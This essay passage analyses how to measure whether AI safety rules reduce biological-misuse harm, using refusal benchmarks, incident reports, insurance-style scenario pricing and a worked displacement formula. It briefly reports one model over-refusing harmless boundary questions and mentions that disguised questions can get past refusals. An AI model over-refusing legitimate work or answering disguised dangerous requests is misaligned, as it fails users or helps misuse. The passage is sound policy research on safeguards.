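Observation provides the least evidence about catastrophes, the harms that much of the debate is about. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year and a measure halves it. The chance of a decade without one is then 90 per cent with the measure and 82 per cent without it. Such a decade is likely either way, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the measure worked. It would take about 295 years without a catastrophe for that record alone to favour the conclusion that the measure worked by 20 to 1.

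*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem, that analysts can't assign probabilities to catastrophes they haven't yet imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a second group, of insurance underwriters, estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. The groups would work independently and repeat the process regularly. American insurers already do a version of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

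In the simplest insurance model, the expected yearly loss is the number of loss events expected each year multiplied by the average loss per event. Underwriters could price the same AI scenario with and without a partial measure. If they estimated that a $200 billion attack had a 0.5 per cent chance of happening each year without the measure and a 0.3 per cent chance with it, the measure would reduce the expected loss by $400 million a year.

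A detailed scenario is useful because its writer has to decide which model the attackers use and what they do if it refuses. A vague scenario can leave out displacement to other models. The probabilities assigned to scenarios are still judgements, however, and even a long list may omit the scenario that happens.

### What incident reports could add

Smaller incidents and near misses are frequent enough to count, but a new rule can change how many become public. Suppose the covered developers have 40 incidents a year and disclose 5 per cent of them. A rule then cuts incidents to 20 a year and makes developers disclose half of them. The public count rises from two to ten even though incidents have halved. Here the measure itself causes the disclosure bias described earlier. Introducing the reporting duty a year before the safety duties would give evaluators a fairer baseline.

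The reporting duty would also have to reach developers that the safety rule leaves out. The state laws require incident reports only from developers that have trained a very large model. If an attacker moves to a smaller model, the incident can be missing from the official figures, and the rule then appears to have prevented harm that it only displaced.

Incident reports would be more informative if they recorded which models an offender tried first and which refused. A few hundred such histories could show how people find uncovered models. On their own, they would still exaggerate displacement, because people who give up after a refusal cause no incident to report. Correcting for this would require covered developers to supply the number of people they turned away.

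### Giving every model the same test

Testing models on a common set of questions avoids disclosure bias because the tester asks every model the same things. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 biology questions to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. A model should refuse the 398 dangerous questions when a general user asks them and answer the 144 harmless ones. The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the dangerous questions. The model with the highest rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, mostly ones close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous.

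Such a test can give a rough figure for efficacy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of the dangerous questions in May 2026 and 73.5 per cent on 2 July, so the share it answered fell by about half, from 54.5 to 26.5 per cent. If a rule had caused the change, the rule's efficacy against direct questions would be around 0.5.

In the same retest, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent, and that of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2 to 68 per cent. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. An evaluator who tested once before a rule and once after it could easily mistake this kind of drift for the rule's effect, so evaluators would need to test every few weeks.

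The results also bear on displacement, since someone refused by a stricter model could usually get some sort of answer elsewhere without much searching. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and combining the answers of six models raised the total only to 388.

Marshall and colleagues checked whether a model gave the requested information, but not whether it was correct or complete enough to use. The most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight, so their answers may well have been worse. The researchers also asked directly and didn't try to get around refusals. A model that refuses a plain question may answer a disguised one, so its true efficacy may be lower than its score suggests.

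Even a good measure of how much a model helps people is only loosely related to harm. The randomised trial of laboratory work found no statistically significant overall benefit from mid-2025 models, though so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could have missed one. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that if a later trial found a fivefold benefit, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that removed most of the help a model gives might remove much less of the risk.

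*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across developers. It recommends shared benchmarks, and separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. It also says that current tests mostly examine the model and miss other protections, such as monitoring after release and checks on who gets access. A developer that relies on those protections could score badly and still prevent a lot of misuse.

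### An estimate for three developers

Suppose a new rule covers three developers, and an evaluator has gathered what evidence there is about one kind of harm that adds up across sources. The best guesses are a risk share of 0.7, an efficacy of 0.6, displacement of 0.3 and spillover of 0.05. The formula gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.309

so total harm falls by about 31 per cent. With a pessimistic value for every input (0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0), it falls by 4 per cent. With an optimistic risk share of 0.9, efficacy of 0.8 and displacement of 0.1, and the same spillover of 0.05, it falls by about 65 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but the ranges are not especially wide given how little anyone has measured.

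The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their best guesses.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Reduction in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk share | 0.5 | 0.9 | 24 to 38% |
| Efficacy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 21 to 41% |
| Displacement | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 to 39% |
| Spillover | 0 | 0.05 | 29 to 31% |

Displacement changes the result most, by 29 percentage points and mostly downward, because it is the input the evaluator knows least about. A change of 0.1 in efficacy has a slightly larger effect than the same change in displacement (4.9 points against 4.2). Spillover has little effect here, but it would add 9 points if the other developers copied enough of the rule to cut their own harm by 30 per cent.

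The range from 4 to 65 per cent makes the extremes look more likely than they are. Suppose the inputs are independent, and each has a 25 per cent chance of its pessimistic value, a 25 per cent chance of its optimistic value and a 50 per cent chance of its best guess. The 4 per cent result then has a 1 in 256 chance. The average reduction is 27 per cent, slightly below the best-guess result, because displacement could be further above its best guess than below it. The rule has about a 30 per cent chance of removing less than a fifth of the harm, mostly because displacement may be high.

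The inputs probably aren't independent, though, because a stricter safeguard may drive more people to other models. If raising efficacy from 0.6 to 0.8 also raised displacement from 0.3 to 0.5, the total reduction would fall from 31 to just under 30 per cent, although the evaluator would see much better results at the three developers.

Better data on displacement would therefore be the most valuable, particularly for ruling out failure. If research narrowed displacement to between 0.2 and 0.4, the full range would shrink from 4–65 per cent to 12–58 per cent. Narrowing efficacy to between 0.5 and 0.7 instead would give 5–57 per cent, which lowers the top of the range but means the rule might still do almost nothing.

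Sudden changes like the one at Gemini could provide some of that data. When one developer's model starts refusing many more dangerous questions within a few weeks, researchers could check whether similar questions soon become more common on other models. They would need records from rival developers and from the companies that host open-weight models, and would still miss people who run a model on their own computers. A rise would give a minimum figure for how many people switched, and tests of the models they switched to would show how much help they could get there.
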